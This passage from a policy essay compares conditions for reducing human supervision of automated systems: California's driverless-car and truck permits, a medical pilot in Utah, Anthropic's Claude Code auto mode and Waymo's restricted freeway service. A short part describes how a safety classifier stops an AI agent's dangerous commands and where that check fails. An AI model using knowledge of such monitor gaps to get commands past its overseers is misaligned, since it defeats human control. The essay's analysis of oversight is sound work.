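Kodiak's 93% figure is presumably the share of the planned arguments and evidence that it has finished. It can't be converted into a failure rate or the probability that the truck is safe. For example, if a hypothetical safety case had 100 parts and the seven unfinished ones included proof that the truck can stop safely after a brake failure, the truck might be unable to handle that failure at all, even with 93% of the parts finished.

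The percentage also depends on what Kodiak puts on its list. It would fall if the company added a newly discovered hazard, even though the company had learned something useful, and it would rise if the company deleted a difficult requirement. If Kodiak published the list and recorded changes to it, outsiders could at least tell whether a rising percentage came from new evidence.

### The conditions side by side

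Utah's pilots provide a comparison from medicine, and Anthropic's change to Claude Code provides one from software. The table's medical example is Legion's pilot because its first condition includes a pass mark.

| | What it counts | Over how much operation | Who checks | Does it test the person's catch rate? | What can hold the system back or return it to closer supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
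| California: before driverless car tests | Miles, crashes, system failures, hard braking | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | The DMV, using the company's reports | No | The DMV can refuse the permit |
| California: before public driverless service | Miles, crashes, hard braking, stranded cars | 50,000 driverless miles | The DMV, using the company's reports | No | The DMV can limit roads, hours or fleet size, or put a person back aboard |
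| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium: before a driver supervises on public roads | Driving record, knowledge, skills | No set amount | The company | Partly: training includes planted faults, but has no required catch rate | Failing an assessment; a later decline in the driver's skills |
| Legion's pilot in Utah | Physicians' agreement with the software | First 250 cases | Reviewing physicians | No | Agreement of 98% or less |
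| Auto mode in Claude Code | Dangerous commands stopped | 1,053 test sessions | Anthropic, with a research vendor | Yes | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session |

Only Anthropic measured how often people who didn't know the test's purpose caught planted failures. The low catch rate became an argument for replacing them. But Anthropic published the result when it announced the new default, so outsiders could not see beforehand what result would have stopped the change.

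The last column also lists very different kinds of protection. Claude Code's automatic return to manual approval responds quickly to danger the classifier recognizes, but it doesn't help when the classifier wrongly allows a command. The DMV can respond to failures that a car's software doesn't recognize, but only after someone reports them.

Legion's pass mark is clear, but it could be met even if the physicians were careless. California requires many kinds of evidence but sets no pass mark. A better condition would combine a pass mark with a check of the people whose judgments count toward it. For example, Utah could add some renewals with known errors to those it sends to reviewing physicians, then remove them before they reach a pharmacy.

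### The cost of waiting

Developers argue that keeping a person in place too long can cause deaths by delaying a safer system. Suppose a driverless fleet could replace 100 million miles of human driving a year. At the human rate in RAND's figures, those miles produce 77 reported injuries. If the fleet had 80% fewer, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 additional injuries. But if it had twice as many, deploying it would add 77 injuries a year.

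The argument for moving quickly is therefore strong only if the system is probably safer, and the public needs the company's data to judge whether it is. Critics object that companies choose their own measures and withhold others. They have a point, since Tesla at first hid its descriptions of crashes, and all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their cars.

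The developers also need to explain why supervision would prevent the benefit. A car with a safety driver can replace a human-driven car too, and it should be at least as safe as the same car without one if the driver rarely intervenes harmfully. Delay leads to more deaths mainly because keeping the driver makes rides too expensive for the fleet to grow. This harm is much smaller when a company has only a few test cars.

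California's minimum mileage causes little delay by itself. Ten cars driving 10 hours a day at 25 miles per hour would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days. Ten trucks driving the same hours at 50 miles per hour would cover 500,000 miles in 100 days. Preparing a safety case and waiting for the DMV to review it could take much longer.

Companies and labor disagree sharply over driverless trucks. Until 2026, California didn't allow driverless heavy trucks, and it had fallen behind Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Kodiak's Daniel Goff welcomed the new rules, saying they "allow innovation to proceed" with transparency and state oversight. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV over them (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Days later, Kodiak and its competitor Aurora received the first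 permits to test trucks under the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome, since Kodiak wants to sell driverless trucks and the Teamsters' members could lose their jobs. Neither interest shows whether the trucks are safe. Publishing the takeover and mileage reports would help both sides argue from the same evidence.

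### Waymo's return to supervised freeway driving

In November 2026, California restricted a driverless service that was already carrying passengers. Waymo had tested on the state's freeways for years before it began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). These rides began before the 2026 rules, so the 25,000-mile requirement for a new type of road didn't apply to them.

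On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service that month. As part of a recall, it updated its software to handle construction and emergency closures better (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). The cars then began to return to freeways in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

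Just over three months later, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow or stop the traffic behind them. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted it from November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

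Waymo pointed out that nobody was injured and no cars collided in the Highway 101 incidents. But people were working in the closed lanes, so waiting for an injury would have been a poor policy. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order didn't apply there. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist aboard, which seems compatible with the order, which covers driverless vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*.

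The system for returning a car to closer supervision worked quickly once the incidents were known. The decision to let the cars back onto freeways in July worked less well. The software update may have reduced incursions, but it didn't prevent them, and this apparently wasn't clear from the evidence available at the time.

More test miles might not have revealed it either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car encounters an active freeway closure once every 10,000 miles on average and wrongly enters one in five. It would have a 61% chance of driving 25,000 miles without entering a closure. Testers should therefore count closures as well as miles.

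Waymo would need about 300 encounters with closures, with the updated car entering none of them, to show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than 1 in 100. At one encounter every 10,000 miles, that would take 3 million miles of ordinary driving. Waymo could reach 300 much sooner by sending supervised cars to known closures and building realistic ones on a test track. If the specialist takes over before a car reaches the cones, Waymo would also have to simulate whether the car would have stopped by itself.
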